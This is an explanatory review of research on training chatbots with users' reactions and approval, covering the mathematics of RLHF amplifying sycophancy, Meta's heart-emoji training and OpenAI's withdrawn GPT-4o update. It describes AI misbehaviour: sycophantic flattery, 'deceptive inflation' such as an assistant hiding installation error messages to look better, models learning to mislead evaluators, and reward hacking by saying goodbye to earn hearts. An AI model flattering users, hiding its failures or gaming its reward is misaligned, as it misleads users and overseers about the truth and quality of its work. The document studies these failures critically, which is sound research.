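People also react in writing, which can be recorded without a camera. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained chatbots on written reactions in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), before developers turned to emoji feedback and simulated emotion scores. They put more than 40 simple chatbots on a website and collected 14,232 exchanges with users. Software scored the users' side of each conversation for positive mood, shifts from negative to positive mood, laughter (counted by the number of "ha"s), words typed and the length of the conversation. The bots also earned reward for asking questions and for staying close in meaning to what the user had written.

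The researchers trained new bots on these stored conversations so they could test each one before it talked to the public. A bot that only maximized the reward asked a question on every turn and always used the maximum number of words, producing lines like "where did you say to me?" The reward for questions depended only on what the bot said, so asking one every turn was an easy way to collect it.

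To prevent this, the researchers added a KL penalty, a term that charges the policy for moving away from the model it started from. For each word, training then aims to raise

$$\frac{r}{c} - \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $c$ sets how much it counts. The bot has seen the conversation $s$ and is choosing the next word $a$. The starting model gives that word the probability $p$, and the new policy gives it the probability $\pi$. If the starting model would choose a word 2% of the time and the new policy chooses it 80% of the time, the charge is the logarithm of 40, or about 3.7. The word has to earn enough reward to be worth that.

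Bots trained with the KL penalty kept to plausible English. They also became more cheerful, polite and supportive, presumably because such talk had drawn good reactions in the stored conversations. A KL penalty discourages any large change, whether it helps the user or merely pleases them.

Paid online workers then talked to the bots and rated them on five seven-point scales, for a total of up to 35. The bot trained only on users' mood scored 15.4, while one trained on users' upvotes and downvotes scored 13.0. Jaques and colleagues took this as support for implicit feedback, noting that people voted too rarely to provide a good training signal. But both scores had a margin of error of about 1.5 points, and the advantage disappeared in a follow-up with about three times as many exchanges. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020)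 reports 14.4 for the bot trained on mood and 14.5 for the one trained on votes.

The follow-up checked its signals against users' votes, whereas the earlier work had mostly assumed its signals were valid. It compared the scores of messages that users had voted up with those they had voted down. Users' mood and laughter tracked the votes, but the length of the conversation did not. This matters because longer conversations are an obvious thing for a company to reward. A user may keep typing because they enjoy talking to the bot, or because it still hasn't answered their question.

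In the 2020 results, reactions and ratings also moved in opposite directions. Both trained bots in this table learned from a combination of rewards with a KL penalty, using slightly different algorithms.

| Bot | Positive reactions from users (0 is average) | Total rating out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.04 | 16.0 |
| First trained bot | 0.10 | 12.2 |
| Second trained bot | 0.25 | 11.3 |

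Training increased the reactions it rewarded, as people laughed more and wrote more cheerfully. Yet they rated both trained bots well below the starting model, which had no such training. That gap is large enough to be meaningful, though the difference between the two trained bots is too small to mean much.

Jaques and colleagues suspect that repetition was the cause. The data were limited, and the bots may have settled on a narrow range of conversations that had once earned high rewards. In line with this, a bot trained only to avoid repeating itself, without using people's reactions, got 15.5, the highest total of any bot trained on a single reward. More data might therefore have closed much of the gap. The researchers also doubt that their rewards fully covered what makes a conversation good.

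### How closely expressions follow feelings

Software that does well on posed emotions can do badly on real ones. Hoque and Picard tested five standard classifiers on clips of people who were frustrated, delighted or neutral. When office workers acted out the emotions, the best classifier was right 88% of the time. When a faulty web form really frustrated students and a video of a laughing baby cheered them up, the best classifier was right 48% of the time, and answering "neutral" every time would have scored 38%. The classifiers used pitch, loudness and pauses as well as faces, so adding the voice did not solve the problem.

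These classifiers used averages over each clip, much as the sketch experiment averaged a viewer's expression over the time spent looking at a drawing. Averaging removes information about how a smile grows and fades over time. Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, then looked for differences in that timing.

Classifiers have improved greatly since then, but the difficulty with posed faces remains. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers have confused the question of what faces people make when they feel something with two questions about observers: how accurately they guess the feeling, and how they respond to a face regardless of what the person feels. A training signal depends mainly on the first question, but studies have traditionally used posed faces, which are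 a poor guide to the faces people make when they feel something. A detector could agree perfectly with human observers about posed photographs and still mistake the frustrated students for happy ones.

Recent studies of unposed faces suggest that this is a real danger. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) showed joyful, sad, frightening and neutral videos to 148 Korean adults and compared the emotions software read in their faces with the emotions they reported. The two did not always match. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, people spoke in video calls under conditions meant to make them angry, joyful or sad, and they reported feeling the intended emotions. But the anger and sadness in their faces did not differ significantly between conditions, and their faces showed about as much joy when they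 were angry as when they were joyful.

It is hard to tell from this whether the speakers' anger did not show on their faces or the software missed it. Better software would help only in the second case.

More encouragingly, *More than just smiling* examined positive emotions in natural settings and found signs that several of them have distinct facial patterns beyond the smile. A detector that recognized these patterns might distinguish delight from politeness better than the software of 2018 could. All of this recent work is about faces, though, so it doesn't show how well current models recognize emotion in a voice or a written message.

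People also differ in how much emotion they show. The review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* reports that spontaneous expressions of happiness, sadness and fear are broadly similar across cultures but vary in intensity and frequency. For instance, people from East Asian groups tended to tone down their expressions more than people from individualistic cultures.

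Comparing each viewer's reactions with their own average, as in the sketch experiment, only partly corrects for this. Suppose two people enjoy a drawing equally, but one person's smile score rises 10 points above their average and the other's rises 4. The first person's taste would then count for more in training. Dividing each rise by that person's usual range would make the scores comparable, given enough recordings of each person.

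Rescaling can't help when people's expressions differ in kind. *Mismatching Expressions* compared autistic and non-autistic people's angry, happy and sad faces, and found that one group could look more expressive than the other in one part of the face and less expressive in another. A detector trained mostly on one group may therefore misread the other, even after rescaling. Cui and colleagues warn of the same risk in their own method, and suggest training the software on the person who will use it. Training it the way they trained theirs would require recordings of each new user reacting to events whose value to that user was already known.

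## Why rewarding approval favours pleasing answers over true ones

Even if software could read every reaction correctly, so that each reward matched what a person felt about an answer, training on those rewards could make a chatbot less truthful, because people sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a true one. Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for telling people what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. A sycophantic person usually knows what they are doing, but a language model can become sycophantic without any intention to deceive, because training makes highly rewarded answers more common.

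### How training magnifies a small advantage

In RLHF, developers usually try to get as much reward as they can while paying a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single question, they want the policy $\pi$ that makes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

as large as possible. The sums run over all possible answers $y$. Each answer earns a reward $r(y)$, and has probability $p(y)$ under the starting model and $\pi(y)$ under the new one. The number $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is.

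At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This means that

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

must have the same value for every answer, since otherwise it would pay to move probability towards the answer with the highest value. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, base their analysis on this formula, though their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here.

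Suppose a user asks whether their business plan is sound, and it isn't. The chatbot can either praise the plan or answer candidly. The starting model praises it 20% of the time, praise gets 0.3 more reward than candour, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of praise by $e^{0.3/0.1} = e^{3}$, or about 20. The odds rise from 1 to 4 to about 5 to 1, so the trained model praises the plan about 83% of the time.

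The result depends heavily on the starting model and the penalty. This table shows how often the trained model would flatter, with the same 0.3 advantage in reward:

| Flattery before training | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 83% | 99% |
| 2% | 5% | 29% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 29% |

A starting model that almost never flatters is fairly safe unless the penalty is light. Shapira and colleagues similarly argue that training has little sycophancy to amplify if the starting model is already confident of the right factual answer, whatever the user believes.

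A reward gap of 0.3 may not sound like much, and it isn't. Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

With a gap of 0.3, people would choose the flattering answer in about 57% of comparisons, but the trained model can end up flattering 83% of the time. These percentages are illustrative, because real training only approximates this optimum and developers may rescale the rewards. But the formula contains only rewards and starting probabilities, with no term for whether an answer is true or what the model believes.

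### When a bias in people's comparisons grows

Real questions have many possible answers, some of them flattering and good in other ways. Shapira and colleagues therefore take questions in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Training increases agreement exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among the agreeing answers than among the corrections. (The averages give more weight to answers that the starting model is more likely to produce.)

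If the KL penalty is heavy, training favours the group of answers with the higher average reward. If the penalty is light, a few answers with very high rewards can determine which group it favours. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1 point, while nine corrections in ten earn nothing and the tenth, an exceptionally clear one, earns 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, and under the heavier penalty, with $\beta$ at 2, training makes it more common. Under the lighter penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.5, training favours correction instead, because the exceptionally clear corrections become so much more likely. In the same way, a few highly rewarded pieces of flattery could outweigh many solid corrections.

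The average reward gap depends on how strongly people prefer one answer when comparing two, as well as how often. Suppose people prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where agreeing would be absurd or dangerous. Overall, they prefer agreement in about 54% of comparisons. Yet under the Bradley–Terry formula, agreement gets a slightly lower average reward, because people reject it so overwhelmingly in the absurd or dangerous cases. A mild preference for flattery therefore doesn't necessarily produce a sycophantic model if people firmly reject the worst cases.

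Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or an objection. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that supported the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On the other 60–70%, the correcting answers scored at least as high.

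The researchers next tested whether the scores predict behaviour. They had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected one more likely to be sycophantic on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less likely where it scored correction higher. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the 30–40% figure is less secure. The researchers produced the two sets of answers with different instructions, and the agreeing answers may have had a more encouraging style that raised their scores independently of the agreement. They also used fairly small public reward models, which may differ from those that companies train privately.

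To stop the amplification, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that works is

$$\lambda = \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average among corrections. No penalty applies if this is negative. In the business-plan example, $\lambda$ comes to 0.3, which cancels the advantage of praise and leaves the model praising bad plans 20% of the time, as it did before training. The penalty therefore prevents an increase but doesn't remove the sycophancy that was already there.

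The paper proves that this is the smallest sufficient change to the trained policy, but doesn't test it in training. It cites an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model selected the best of several answers. Developers would also need software that can detect when an answer endorses a false belief, which is hard when the belief is implicit or the answer endorses it through selective framing. Training a model against such software could teach it to agree in ways the software fails to detect.

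Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who writes a message also judges the answer, because an outside evaluator may not share the user's misconception. If they are right, socially grounded feedback would be especially prone to the bias, since the person who gives the thumbs-up or smile is usually the one who asked the question.

### Where the bias enters

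*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an influential early study, looked for this bias in people's comparisons of answers. The researchers took pairs of answers from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. They described each pair with 23 features and used a statistical model to find which features predicted people's choices. The model correctly predicted the choice for 71.3% of held-out pairs, nearly as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. This kind of analysis can show that agreement and approval are correlated, but it can't rule out that some quality missing from the list of features explains both.

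Agreement is often the right response. A chatbot that agrees that Paris is the capital of France isn't flattering the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated claims that deserve agreement from claims that don't. They used an AI grader to score how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

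| Dataset | Who chose | Gap overall | Gap when the user made a false moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open platform | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. They conclude that it is too broad to say people teach models to flatter because they generally like flattery. But the Chatbot Arena users strongly preferred agreement in just the cases where a friend ought to disagree. This fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own messages, but the support is weak because the datasets also differ in their topics and in the instructions people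 received. This part of the study also examined people's choices without training models on them, so it can't show how much sycophancy those choices would cause.

Replacing human judges with AI ones doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write grading instructions for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that validate the user's views, and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. For each value, the researchers then trained a small language model using an AI judge that followed these instructions, and a matching model using instructions that favoured the opposite value.

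After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. The difference was small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, and 20 values picked at random gave mixed results. So the experiment shows that a well-meant instruction can reward flattery, but not how often this happens.

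Some agreement also appears after training, when an assistant receives information about its user. In a test of 14 models with invented users, placing a short profile of the user just before their message increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. Agreement increased in every model, by between 0.3 and 21.4 points.

People's choices may also be less stable than training assumes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet.

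This suggests that many people have no firm preference between two unfamiliar answers, so small differences in presentation could decide which one they choose. It doesn't show that people lean towards flattery. It also doesn't show that their original choices were wrong, because the swap came after they chose.

Wu also tested how unreliable choices affect a reward model by reversing some of the choices in its training data. Reversing 10% of them lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most developers to notice. When Wu reversed half of them at random, the choices no longer contained any information about quality, and the reward model tended to give longer answers higher scores. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers then worked no better than picking at random, although the picked answer's score kept rising as the number of answers grew. A developer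 who looked only at the scores would think training was going well.

Wu found that using AI judges doesn't easily solve the problem either. When someone put explicit social pressure on the judges to change their verdicts, the typical judge did so about 91% of the time.

Models may already be sycophantic before developers train them on preference judgements. The stage before this preference training is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The tests measured whether the models abandoned correct answers when a user objected, echoed the user's opinions, and indulged users who asked for personal advice.

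After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the other five, the score stayed the same or fell. One model, Tülu 3, became less likely to abandon correct answers (from 50.9% to 45.1%) but more likely to echo opinions (from 84.8% to 92.0%).

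These results conflict with the common claim that human approval is the main cause of sycophancy, but not with the formula, which takes the starting model as given and allows training to make it more or less sycophantic. A model that already echoes opinions about 92% of the time can't get much worse. The Tülu results also fit the idea that people reward corrections on questions of fact but agreement on matters of opinion, though Yang and colleagues didn't test that explanation. They did find that, for all three models, the answers people or AI judges chose scored higher on an internal measure of sycophancy than the ones they rejected.

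The models in this study are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Much of the text they imitated came from larger AI models that had gone through preference training, so they may have copied some of their sycophancy from those models. The study also covers fixed collections of comparisons, which may have weaker effects than live reactions from users. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that removing approval from training would be enough to make a chatbot candid.

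### When people see only part of what happened

Even people who dislike flattery can reward a bad answer if they can't tell it is bad. This problem is called partial observability, because the person giving feedback sees only part of what the system did. For example, users can give a thumbs-up to an answer that ChatGPT based on web pages they haven't read.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF teaches a model under these conditions. They distinguish the true value $G$ of what an AI system did from $G_{\text{obs}}$, the value that a person would expect after seeing only part of it. The person's overestimation error is

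$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G)$$

Ordinary RLHF treats people's judgements as if they had seen everything, so it trains the policy to increase $G_{\text{obs}}$. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with the policy that is truly best, it meets two conditions:

1. People overestimate it more, so its average $E^+$ is higher.
2. It looks better to people, so its average $G_{\text{obs}}$ is higher.

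One of the paper's examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. In a version with made-up numbers, the installation works half the time, and a working installation is worth 10 points. A failure with a visible error message loses 4 points, while a failure with a hidden one loses 5, because it takes longer to discover and fix. The assistant could also do nothing, which is worth 0.

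The user sees only a log. If the log shows neither success nor an error, the user thinks there is a 30% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 70% chance that it didn't try. An empty log therefore looks like a loss of 1.5 points.

| What the assistant does | True average value | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any error | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 2.5 | 4.25 |
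| Does nothing | 0 | −1.5 |

Hiding errors is worse than showing them but looks better, so RLHF favours it. Hiding errors also meets both conditions for deceptive inflation. A user would reward the assistant for showing its errors only if they were more than 80% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues simulated their own version and found that the trained policy switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. The people in these simulations were mathematical models, so the result confirms the calculation but doesn't show how suspicious real users are.

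The definition doesn't refer to the system's thoughts. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, says in the AXRP podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the researchers avoided assuming the system can model what people believe. A system meets the definition if trial and error leads it to behaviour that misleads people and earns their approval. Emmons compares this with how he swept debris under the couch as a child when his parents told him to clean the house. A child who does this presumably knows why, but a trained policy could do it merely because rooms with debris under the couch got better feedback than rooms with debris on the floor.

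The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raises a difficulty with defining deception without reference to the AI's thoughts. Suppose a robot opens the fridge, and its owner somehow concludes that the robot has cleaned the house. The robot's behaviour could count as deceptive, even though most people would blame the owner. Emmons replies that the definition fits ordinary usage best when the behaviour results from training. If opening the fridge kept earning the robot a thumbs-up, RLHF would teach it to open the fridge, and calling the behaviour deceptive would seem more natural.

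People can also underestimate a system. This leads to another distortion, which Lang and colleagues call *overjustification*, where the policy corrects people's low opinion of it but does a worse job overall as a result. In Emmons's version, he carries a broom through the living room so that his parents, who are watching television, can see he is cleaning. Nobody is deceived, but his route is longer and his parents miss part of their programme. A chatbot might similarly describe every step of its work to a user who only wanted the answer.

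Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two possibilities when what happened fully determines what people see and RLHF has unlimited data. Under those conditions, if RLHF produces a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy wouldn't look best to people, the policy it produces must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem doesn't establish how large the damage will be, and it could be trivial if people see nearly everything that matters.

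*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares how well people could judge a language model's answers before and after RLHF, in a study that took 150 hours of their time. The researchers knew which answers were correct, so they could measure how often people accepted wrong ones. After RLHF, this false positive rate rose by 24% on a question-answering task and by 18% on a programming task. Nobody designed the rewards to encourage deception, and the researchers describe the training as standard practice.

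This is direct evidence that training on approval can make mistakes harder to spot. It doesn't show that the models were trying to mislead people, since answers can become more convincing because unconvincing ones received less reward. The result also depends on who is judging and how much time and help they have. The study is about answers that seem correct rather than answers that please, so it supports the argument about partial observability more than the one about flattery.

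### Training for warmth and for persuasion

People often react well to warmth, so a model trained on their reactions may become warmer, as the 2019 dialogue bots did. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) studies how warmth affects accuracy. The researchers trained models on answers rewritten in a warmer style. The instructions for rewriting were to express empathy, validate the user's feelings and sound like a trusted friend, while keeping every factual detail.

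The warmer models became less reliable and more sycophantic, even though the rewriting was meant to change only the tone. This may be because models learn tone and content together. In the human writing they learn from, people comforting a friend probably don't often correct the friend's facts, so a model that shifts towards comforting language may also let more mistakes pass.

The experiment can't show that rewarding approval would have the same effect, because the researchers chose the warm style themselves. The reactions did make the dialogue bots warmer, but those bots were far weaker and the researchers weren't testing their factual accuracy. Together, the two studies make it plausible that training on approval would reduce accuracy somewhat even if no user ever rewarded a false statement. A single experiment that trained a modern model on users' reactions, then tested whether it became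 warmer and made more errors as a result, would be much stronger evidence.

Persuasion training comes closer to using people's responses as a signal. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers measured how people's beliefs changed when they discussed political issues with language models. They then tried to make models more persuasive in two ways. They had a model imitate conversations selected from the 9,000 most persuasive dialogues in an earlier study, and they fitted a reward model to 56,283 further conversations about 707 issues to predict at each turn how far the person's belief would change. They reported that such training can substantially increase persuasiveness.

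A reward model that predicts opinion change gives a false statistic that moves someone's opinion by 10 points the same score as a true one that moves it by 10, and a higher score than a true one that moves it by 5. Under the RLHF formula, a policy trained on these scores would use the false statistic more often wherever it was more persuasive. The policy would stay accurate only where the truth was at least as persuasive, or where developers rewarded accuracy separately.

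The researchers set out to make these models persuasive and gave them persuasion strategies to follow, so the results don't show that an ordinary assistant would learn to persuade people from thumbs-up ratings. Changing someone's belief also differs from winning their approval, because a person may be persuaded by an argument and still strongly dislike whoever made it. A model trained on smiles would learn to avoid such arguments.

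## What happened when chatbots were trained on users' reactions

Meta and OpenAI have each trained chatbots on ordinary users' reactions and published accounts of what went wrong. Other developers have replaced the users with language models that simulate a person and report how that person feels.

### Hearts on Meta AI

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to earn more heart emojis. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. They do this for about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly.

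The researchers chose hearts partly because of their link with retention, meaning that a new user is still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They compared users' first-day reactions with whether those users stayed, adjusting for differences such as how many prompts they had sent.

| First-day reaction | Change in the odds of staying when its rate is 10 percentage points higher |
|---|---|
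| Heart | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot are probably more likely both to give hearts and to come back. The link is also weak at realistic rates, since 10 percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of hearts. The most successful version of the model raised that average from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the table implies that this increase would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

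To build the reward model, the researchers labelled each reply 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. They used a million examples, chosen so that 10% had hearts. A reply could get a 0 because the user hated it, or because the user loved it but didn't react. The reward model still scored a reply with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time.

Each heart rates a single answer rather than comparing two answers to the same prompt. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons and randomly discarded one answer from each pair. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers.

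The heart model also predicted how many hearts real users would give. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. The researchers suggest using it, alongside other checks, to block releases that would earn fewer hearts. But the developers had not trained any of these ten versions to earn hearts, so the correlation can't show how accurate the predictions would be for a chatbot that had learned to exploit the heart model's mistakes.

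Some of those mistakes matter for safety. The reward model tended to give low scores to valid refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused them. For example, refusing to help someone stalk an ex-partner protects the ex-partner, but the reaction comes from the person who was refused. The researchers tried filtering such cases out of the data, but this hardly helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward. The heart model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so they considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

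They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three gave the helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At each step, the model wrote four answers and learned from the one with the highest score, subject to a KL penalty. Finally, Meta randomly assigned real users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

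| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is from 1,000 hearts per million prompts to about 1,280. Its 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37%, and the interval for the smaller rise is about 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many. The smaller rise could therefore be due to chance.

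Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a better idea of the size. If the gap of 0.25 between the first and last versions were the same on every prompt, the annotators whose judgements trained the helpfulness model would prefer the version without hearts in about 56% of comparisons, a noticeable but moderate loss. The share of unsafe answers rose by just over one percentage point at both weights. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that training maintained helpfulness and safety, which is a generous reading of these results.

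The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, though their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The researchers also noticed that the model trained with the highest heart weight had begun ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, the model said goodbye each time. When a user greeted a heart-trained version, it answered that it had been nice chatting.

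This happened because satisfied people tend to give a heart as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often. This is reward hacking, but it explains little of the increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" were still twice as likely to get a heart after training, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 2 percentage points of the 28% rise. The warmer tone probably accounts for much more.

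Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts. In one example, a user said their day was going badly. Both replies offered to listen, but the ordinary one ended by asking what was on the user's mind, while the one with the higher heart score ended with reassurance and a list of resources. People differ in which of these endings they would prefer.

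The argument for socially grounded feedback relies on people reacting badly when a system treats them badly, and hearts can't record those reactions. Someone annoyed by an abrupt goodbye gives no heart, but neither does almost anyone else, so the model is penalized very little for annoying people. Training on thumbs-down as well would help with visible faults like this one, though not with valid refusals, which people might mark down.

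### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI used both thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training the ChatGPT update that it later withdrew, and the model was still sycophantic. The company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April 2025, and gave more detail about the training three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the update was meant to make its personality feel more intuitive. The update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that this combination of changes may have caused the problem.

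A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the reward from thumbs scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If $w$ is the weight on thumbs, candour's overall lead is

$$0.2 - 0.5w$$

At a weight of 0.3, candour still earns 0.05 more reward than flattery. If a second change, such as a new use of memory, also makes flattery 0.1 more rewarding, flattery earns 0.05 more than candour. Either change alone would have passed a test. As the RLHF formula shows, training can then turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour.

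The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI says that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI did not intend any of this. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the company later acknowledged that many more of them were asking for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

Some expert testers who tried the model before release were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for it. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as chatbots that mirror their users and users who come to depend on them emotionally, but the release checks did not yet include that work. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. A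 flattering chatbot passes such tests easily because its user has no bad intentions.

The trial with users looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and people seemed to like the model. OpenAI later said it was wrong to trust this result over some testers' feeling that something was off.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model was misbehaving. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback, which had probably helped cause the problem when it was used as a reward in training, also helped OpenAI detect it.

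OpenAI then promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when trials with users went well. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, adds that OpenAI was changing how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

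That would help with flattery that people later regret, but perhaps not with flattery they never recognise. OpenAI said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it did not promise to stop training on them. In a comment that *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* reproduces, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because he did not think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

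It is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI's accounts include no comparison between models trained with and without them, and OpenAI said only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Meta's experiment provides much better causal evidence, because its three versions differed only in the weight given to heart reactions. But Meta measured helpfulness, safety, tone and goodbyes, and did not report whether the model had become more likely to agree with false beliefs. The two cases are strong evidence that training on approval changes a chatbot's manner, but weaker evidence that it caused the harm in the OpenAI case.

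### Training on simulated feelings

A developer who trains on simulated users doesn't have to wait for rare hearts or experiment on real people. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, did this at the Chinese technology company Tencent. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, played people who wanted to talk about something upsetting. For each conversation, it received a personality, a background story, a goal and a hidden wish. After every reply from the chatbot, it worked out how the person would feel, updated an emotion score from 0 to 100, and wrote the person's next message. The chatbot's reward for the conversation was

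$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

where $e_T$ is the emotion score at the end. If the score fell to 0, the conversation ended early.

The researchers trained a small open model with 7 billion parameters on 500 such scenarios. The best version wrote out its reasoning before each reply. On 100 new scenarios, its average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 79.9 of a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and the share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. A version that answered directly reached 61.7. The best version lost only about one point on a maths test and two on a test of following instructions. In ordinary chat, which it had not trained on, its score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1, and stayed well below GPT-4o's 80.9.

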